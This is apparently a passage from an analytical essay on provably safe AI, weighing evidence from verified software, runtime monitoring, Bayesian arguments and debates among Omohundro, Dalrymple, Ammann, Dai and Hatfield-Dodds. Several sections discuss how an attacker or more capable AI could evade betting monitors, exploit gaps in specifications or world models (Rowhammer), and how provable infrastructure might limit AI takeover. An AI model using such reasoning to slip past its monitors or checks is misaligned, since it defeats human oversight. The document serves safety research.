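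Operating records are another source of evidence. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) tested this on Autoware, an open-source program for self-driving cars. The researchers proved that, under stated conditions, a simple model of a car stays close to its path and can reach a target point at the right speed. They then ran Autoware on 163 simulated routes and examined the logs, divided into thousands of short segments, to see whether the conditions had held. These are the results for a speed tolerance of 0.8 metres per second:

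| Simulator | Position tolerance | Conditions held, target reached | Conditions held, target missed | Condition broken, target reached | Condition broken, target missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 20 cm | 83.9% | 0% | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Simple | 5 cm | 63.9% | 0% | 6.6% | 20.1% |
| Detailed | 20 cm | 77.3% | 0% | 1.2% | 10.3% |
| Detailed | 5 cm | 43.7% | 0% | 3.8% | 39.8% |

The remaining segments did not meet the conditions at the start. The car never missed its target while the conditions held, even in the more detailed simulator. Segments where a condition was broken but the car still reached its target were in effect false alarms. In the simple simulator, the tighter tolerance made them six times as common.

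However, seven routes in the simple simulator and 19 in the detailed one produced no logs because planning or control had failed. The records may therefore be missing the worst failures, which would make them less useful.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Dalrymple's example of a specification allows less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. A team could try to support such a figure without a world model by running the system many times and counting failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

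(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1 per cent. Bounding it at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one fails. Running 30,000 trials takes three weeks at one a minute and 82 years at one a day.

A model can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose engineers prove that harm can occur only if two safeguards fail together. They can test each safeguard 300 times and, if neither ever fails, put each failure rate at no more than 1 per cent. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is at most 1 in 10,000. The engineers have avoided tens of thousands of trials by assuming independence, but that assumption is false if, for example, both safeguards use the same power supply.

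The 3/n rule also requires the trials to resemble future use, and an AI can violate this requirement without hostile intent. The warehouse robot might complete 30,000 deliveries through the main corridor and then switch to the shortcut because its model predicts a faster trip. Its record in the corridor provides almost no evidence about the shortcut. An AI that searches hard for better plans will tend to find some that its model overrates.

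An adversary makes errors in the world model harder to find. In the discussion beneath *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro distinguishes chance events that an adversary can't affect, for which ordinary probability works, from events that only appear random. Engineers may have an accurate model of how steel beams bend, based on thousands of tests, but an attacker could later weaken the beams at the factory, and the engineers wouldn't learn of it from those test results.

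Betting monitors are only partly protected against this. Their limit on false alarms still holds, because it covers everything the model allows. Their detection rates may not hold, since an attacker who knows what a monitor tracks can cause a deviation it doesn't track, or do all the damage in a few steps. Omohundro proposes including in the model the ways an attacker could break its assumptions. But someone has to think of those attacks, and a proof checker can't detect which ones are missing.

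## Do these results say anything about the general case?

Most of the field's successes so far involve software or small, well-measured machines, many of them simulated. A success is evidence that the approach can extend to the general case to the extent that it is more likely if the approach can do so than if it cannot. A result that is about equally likely either way is almost no evidence, even if it was hard to achieve and is useful in itself.

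### Two worked examples

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate this comparison. For example, someone might give provable safety a 5 per cent chance of reaching the general case. The figures in these examples are illustrative, not anyone's estimates.

A team tries to build a verified firewall. If the general case is reachable, the team has a 95 per cent chance of success. If it isn't, the chance is still 85 per cent, because engineers designed everything a firewall deals with and can describe what it should do. After a success, the chance that the general case is reachable is:

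(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.85) ≈ 5.6%

Another team tries to give a useful guarantee in a field that scientists understand poorly, such as how people act on advice. The team has a 50 per cent chance of success if the general case is reachable and a 5 per cent chance if it isn't.

| Attempt | Before | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified firewall | 5% | 5.6% | 1.7% |
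| Useful guarantee in a poorly understood field | 5% | 34% | 2.7% |

A successful firewall would raise the probability that the general case is achievable by about half a percentage point, while a failed one would lower it by more than three, because failure is three times as likely if the general case is out of reach. Trying to build one is therefore a good way to detect serious problems early, but success is a poor reason for confidence. In the poorly understood field, almost everyone expects failure, so a failure would barely lower this probability. A success there would be stronger evidence that the general case is achievable, because it would be hard to explain otherwise.

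Verifying more firewalls would add little evidence about the general case. If ten attempts were independent, ten successes would raise the 5 per cent estimate to about 14 per cent. But a team that has verified one firewall will probably manage the next, whether or not the general case is reachable, so most of the evidence comes from the first.

### Which link was in doubt?

The five links in the approach can have very different chances of holding, even if the approach as a whole has a 5 per cent chance. In the table below, the middle column gives the chance that each link holds if the links above it do. These figures multiply to 5 per cent. The last column gives the new total for someone who becomes certain of that link but keeps the other figures the same.

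| Link | Illustrative chance | Chance of the general case if this link is certain |
|---|---|---|
| Proof search | 90% | 5.6% |
| Faithful implementation | 80% | 6.3% |
| Specification | 35% | 14.4% |
| World model | 40% | 12.6% |
| Adoption | 50% | 10.1% |

On these figures, complete success in proof search is worth exactly as much as the firewall in the first example. Certainty about both the specification and the world model would raise the total to 36 per cent, close to the result of the second example. Two people can therefore agree fully on what a team achieved and still disagree about what it implies, because they had doubted different links.

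### Progress that would have come anyway

AI companies are now producing results that provable-safety researchers could have listed as milestones a few years ago. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover the compiled code, so they don't depend on a compiler translating the source code correctly.

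*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one specialist directed AI agents for five weeks using ordinary consumer subscriptions. The agents built a complete system, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture, and verified each layer to a stated standard. Teams of experts had needed years to build comparable systems. The paper does not claim that other people could repeat this, and its author already knew formal methods well.

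Both results remove doubts about the resources that proofs require. They are weak evidence about the general case because AI companies would have improved their models' reasoning anyway. If such a result were 99 per cent likely when the general case is reachable and 98 per cent likely when it isn't, it would raise the probability that the general case is reachable from 5 per cent to only 5.05 per cent.

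In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson argued that if proofs about the physical world were practical, examples would already exist. Omohundro granted in a comment on the post that the limited use of formal methods was some evidence of big obstacles, but he expected this to change as AI became much better at mathematics. Advocates deserve credit for that forecast, which has proved correct for software.

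The same reasoning now poses a challenge for the advocates. When a proof took several person-years, a lack of certified physical systems was weak evidence against them, since few people had the resources to make one even if the method was sound. Proofs now take much less work. If certified software keeps multiplying and certified power grids and laboratories still don't appear, the effort of writing proofs will no longer explain the difference, and the likely obstacles will be the specification and the world model.

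### What could carry over

The general case involves more capable AI and more open surroundings than a firewall does. Early results carry over much better to more capable AI than to more open surroundings.

A proof like the one for the battery doesn't depend on understanding the AI that the gatekeeper checks, so it still holds if a far more capable AI takes over the controls. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* makes the general argument that a proof can rule out an attack without anyone foreseeing the method. Few other safety methods have this property, and it may be the strongest protection available against a superintelligent system whose plans nobody can foresee.

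The argument assumes that the specification and the model are right, and a more capable AI is better at finding where they are wrong. Omohundro gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory in which a program reads certain memory cells over and over, disturbing the electric charge in neighbouring cells until their contents flip. Attackers have used this to extract cryptographic keys. Such a program can consist entirely of permitted instructions, so a proof about the software alone would not exclude the attack. A weak AI might run on that computer for years without discovering the attack. Its clean record would be poor evidence about a stronger AI, even though the same proof applies to both.

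Omohundro regards Rowhammer as a reason to extend the proofs rather than abandon them. The problem has got worse as memory chips have become denser, and attackers have kept beating the defences that human designers add. He wants AI to help design chips that provably behave as their digital description requires.

Reuse is another reason to expect early work to carry over. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that developers can spread the cost of one world model and one specification by using them with many AI systems. If a model of a power grid costs £10 million to write and 20 successive AI controllers use it, it costs £500,000 per controller. But an error in that model would also reach all 20 controllers. A grid model is of little use in a hospital, but the modelling language, the proof checker and the experience of using them carry over between fields. ARIA's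 *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, which Ammann revised in 2026, keeps long-term work on such foundations separate from projects that apply today's tools to particular problems.

### Do many narrow guarantees add up?

Goldhaber and Omohundro hope that narrow applications will gradually cover so much of the world that an AI has little left to attack. In *Provably Safe AI*, they describe expanding a "formally safe zone", which would make an AI takeover harder even before the zone covers everything.

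Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023) shows how this might work against bioterrorism. In its scenario, terrorists use a very capable AI to design a virus and plan its manufacture. They hire a laboratory to make the DNA and assemble the virus, release it from drones, and spread their message through social media. Because the attack needs the DNA, a DNA synthesis machine that provably won't make it would be enough to stop the attack, even if other stages, such as the drones, are unprotected.

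At each stage, though, the terrorists can choose among suppliers. If 95 per cent of the world's DNA machines block the order, they can look for one of the other 5 per cent. Partial coverage prevents many accidents, because accidents aren't directed at unprotected machines, but a determined attacker will look for those machines. Narrow guarantees therefore provide a strong defence only when an attack requires a step that defenders can cover almost completely. DNA synthesis might become such a step, but persuading people over the internet almost certainly won't.

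Guarantees about components also have to combine into guarantees about whole systems. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) expected engineers to combine them according to how the components connect. This works for a computer because its designers chose the connections. It is harder for a thousand household batteries on one grid, although engineers know the equations for the wires that connect them. Nobody has comparable equations for how AI systems in banks, hospitals and newspapers affect one another.

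### Fields that have no model

The 2016 paper also identified what may be the main difference between verifying ordinary software and verifying AI. Programmers prove software correct with respect to a machine whose behaviour they know, whereas AI systems, and robots especially, act in surroundings that their designers only partly know.

Language and human psychology are the hardest cases. A model of how people respond to medical advice can't allow for every possible response, because the gatekeeper would then have to block every answer the AI gives. But modellers have no science for deciding which responses they can safely exclude. People also change their behaviour as they get used to an AI, so a model that was right at first could be wrong two years later.

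*Specifications Don't Exist*, an article by Mike Dodds of the verification company Galois, opens by distinguishing things that are difficult from things that are merely expensive. Proving the seL4 kernel correct was expensive because it took 11 person-years, and AI has since greatly reduced that kind of expense. The lack of a specification for good advice is a difficulty, which faster proof search doesn't reduce.

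Ammann expects AI to speed up the writing of world models as well as proofs. An AI trained on most of what people have published may also find it easier to write a good model of human behaviour. There is little evidence for this so far. In Xie and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 wrote far fewer correct specifications than correct programs, even for short programming exercises, where researchers could easily test both.

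At least one research group is already working with language. The abstract of *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a 2026 keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, describes methods for certifying the risk of catastrophic conversations with a chatbot. These methods are meant to give guarantees that generalise better than the results of benchmarks and red teaming.

The relevance of such a certificate to the general case depends on what it covers. A limit on how often a chatbot gives a forbidden kind of answer, in conversations drawn at random from a stated collection, would be a useful improvement on a benchmark. But it wouldn't model what people do with the answers, and it wouldn't apply to attackers, who don't choose conversations at random. A limit that held for any conversation an attacker could devise would be much closer to the second worked example, and much more surprising.

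### Would anyone accept the cost?

A developer who demands a proof for every action gives up every use that nobody can write a specification for. If those uses are valuable, competitors without this rule will win the customers.

One response is to sell powerful AI only as a tool for limited, well-understood tasks. Hatfield-Dodds considers this unstable. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he describes a customer who asks such a tool for the best action, written as a series of commands for a robot. With a few lines of code, the customer can put the question in a loop, which turns the tool into an agent that chooses one action after another. The remedy is to put the gatekeeper on the robot instead of the AI, so that it checks every command regardless of its source. But then safety depends on the owners of robots, DNA machines and power stations, who far outnumber AI companies.

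In software, proofs may save money. According to ARIA, AI agents can write more code in an hour than a human team used to write in months, and people's ability to check that code has not kept pace. A proof lets a company use the code without reading it all. ARIA's 2026 call for proposals states that people can benefit from AI's speed without having to trust the AI.

ARIA has not yet announced the winners of that call, but *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one of the funded projects. Keystone, which involves researchers at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, will build verified software for running language models for many customers at once. A fault in this software could stop the service, or let one customer see another's queries when both share a chip. Companies would have reason to buy a version that provably prevents such faults, especially if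 it runs as fast as the unverified one.

Whether these results generalize depends largely on how often a specification is easier to write than the work itself. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state and took 13 million lines to prove in Lean. A compiler is also much harder to write than its specification, though the gap is smaller. For a marketing plan or a conversation with a grieving relative, the only specification may be a full description of a good one. If most of the economic value of advanced AI lies in work of that kind, success with Keystone will provide little evidence about whether companies would accept proofs elsewhere.

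### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptography is the field with the longest experience in proving security against an intelligent opponent. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, drew on that experience when he questioned the list in *Provably Safe AI*. He acknowledged that his knowledge of cryptography was more than a decade old.

A security proof must start with a definition of what the attacker can do and what counts as a break, and this definition is hard to get right. For example, one that only lets the attacker listen is too weak for a network where attackers can also send altered messages and watch how the receiver reacts. Dai recalled that even cryptographers' much simpler definitions took decades, and asked whether any expert in formal methods thought it feasible to define AI attacks and defences against them in the near future. He also doubted that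 philosophers' understanding of human values and agency was advancing fast enough for anyone to formalise social systems in time.

The comparison should worry advocates, because cryptography is a favourable case. Its objects are mathematical, its attackers act by sending and receiving messages, and everybody agrees on what it means to read a secret. If good definitions took decades there, they may take longer in fields with none of these advantages.

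AI could shorten part of this decades-long delay. Some of it was the human labour of working out what each definition implied, and AI can now do much of that in days. The rest was spent waiting for someone to find an attack that the current definition had left out, as with the key-reinstallation attack on Wi-Fi. AI attackers can speed up that search too, provided defenders can recover from the attacks they learn from. A standards body can repair a protocol after someone breaks its handshake, but defenders may not get that chance after a successful attack by a superhuman AI.

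### Problems to be solved at the first attempt

The May 2026 forum essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence) addresses that worry. If people must solve a problem correctly on the first attempt, the usual record of engineering progress is misleading, because it counts what engineers achieved after their early versions had failed.

Much of the evidence about verified software comes from faults that were found only after the first proofs, as happened with CompCert, Wi-Fi's handshake and the Lean version of zlib. Finding such faults is useful when researchers can try again, but each would have been a failure if only one attempt were allowed.

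Provable safety handles the general case better than most approaches because a proof covers situations that nobody has tried. For example, the rebuilt HACMS quadcopter withstood its first attack. Developers can realistically aim to get properties that lie wholly within the software right the first time. The specification and the world model may still need trial and error, and both leave more room for mistakes in the general case than they do for a quadcopter.

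Operators could also break one dangerous attempt into many safer ones, perhaps by first allowing only actions that people can undo. This helps as long as they can tell which actions are reversible, and they have to rely on the world model for that. Eventually, they would still have to allow a first irreversible action.

Researchers can measure how often verified systems survive their first attack, and should report this separately from how well they do after repairs. ARIA's contest, with six Blue Teams and eight cycles, could provide at most 48 first attacks. If every component survived, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate would be about 6 per cent for components and attackers of that kind. That would be an unacceptable risk of irreversible catastrophe, but a first-attempt record would be more relevant to the general case than any number of components that survived after their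 third repair.

### How much do advocates claim?

All these arguments matter less to someone who never expected to reach the general case, and advocates differ widely on that.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro make the broadest claim, that provably safe systems could counteract every catastrophic risk in an overview by the Center for AI Safety. Those risks include bioterrorism, automated warfare and AI that seeks power for itself. In his exchange with Dai, Omohundro described a future in which provable infrastructure puts absolute limits on the world's total computing power and on uncontrolled self-improvement by AI.

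Dai noticed a gap between this and what Omohundro proposed for the near term, such as proving that voting systems and prediction markets work as designed. Dai thought these aims were more feasible but left many dangers unaddressed, including biological weapons made with AI. He couldn't see how they were an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro replied that the modest aims were only a first stage, and that the later stages were impossible without it. He had signed an open letter calling for a pause, but thought a pause would be valuable only if people used the extra time, and he wanted them to use it to work out provable safety.

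Ammann claims much less, defending the approach only for a limited range of AI capabilities and in fields that science understands well. She argues that it deserves serious investment alongside other methods, but not that it is certain to succeed even within those limits or that it would solve all the risks of AI.

Early results are much stronger evidence for the narrower claim that guarantees will prove useful in well-understood physical fields than they are for the general case. Suppose someone gives the narrower claim even odds. A certified grid controller that beats the present one might have an 80 per cent chance of appearing if the claim is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. Its success would then raise their estimate from 50 to 80 per cent, but might barely change their estimate of the general case. The controller would also achieve part of what Ammann wants, as well as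 being evidence that more is possible.

Some people in the field have narrowed their aims further. The newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) was previously named after guaranteed safe AI. Its author dropped that name, finding the vision in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper too close to science fiction, and now focuses on the less controversial task of securing AI systems and their infrastructure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks formal verification ninth in importance. According to the agenda, verification would protect the parts that people can formally define, leaving an AI agent fewer ways to exploit a system, but would not eliminate every risk.

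The two sides are fairly close on this narrower question. Hatfield-Dodds and Ammann both consider verification an important part of a portfolio of methods. Hatfield-Dodds objected that Dalrymple and colleagues' paper was uncritical about formal verification and too dismissive of other methods. He thinks none of the proposed approaches guarantees safety, because safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around it. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether verification methods could ever extend beyond closed and well-understood fields.

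### Results that would separate the views

A test of the broad claim is useful only if advocates expect the claim to pass and sceptics expect it to fail. Another verified library no longer meets that standard, but the results below would. Each mainly tests one link in the argument.

| Result | Link it tests | What failure would look like |
|---|---|---|
| A proven voltage limit within 5 per cent of normal on a grid of several hundred buses | Proof search | The limit stays too loose however much computing power the verifier gets |
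| A memory chip with a proof against Rowhammer that holds up against attackers who can read and write as they like | Faithful implementation | Attackers flip a bit that the proof covers |
| Formal rules for a biology laboratory that stop dangerous experiments and allow valuable ones | Specification | Experts keep finding dangerous work that the rules permit, or good work that they forbid |
| A limit on harm from an AI adviser that holds for users and topics its modellers never studied | World model | Harm exceeds the limit, or the gatekeeper blocks most useful advice |
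| A company that chooses AI behind a gatekeeper over a cheaper rival without one, with no subsidy or legal duty | Adoption | Customers praise the guarantee and buy the rival |

Of these results, the voltage limit is the least informative about the open world, because engineers already have the equations. It still matters because proof search for continuous systems lags far behind proof search for software. Giraud and colleagues' best limit for their 793-bus grid was 35 per cent.

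The laboratory rules come from an exercise in Hatfield-Dodds's reply to Goldhaber and Omohundro. He asked what world model and specification for a biology laboratory could block unsafe outcomes without blocking Kevin Esvelt's research. Esvelt is a biologist who has studied ways to spread genetic changes through wild populations and also works on preventing engineered pandemics. The exercise is a good test because some of his experiments would be hard to distinguish from dangerous ones by any simple rule.

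The test would also take few resources. A team would need only the rules and a set of past research proposals that biosafety committees had approved or refused, without robots or new proof techniques. An independent group could keep the proposals sealed until the team had published its rules, then count how many approved proposals the rules blocked and how many refused ones they allowed. Both sides could write down beforehand how many mistakes they expected. Even rules that blocked every refused proposal might do worse on kinds of experiment that no committee had yet seen.
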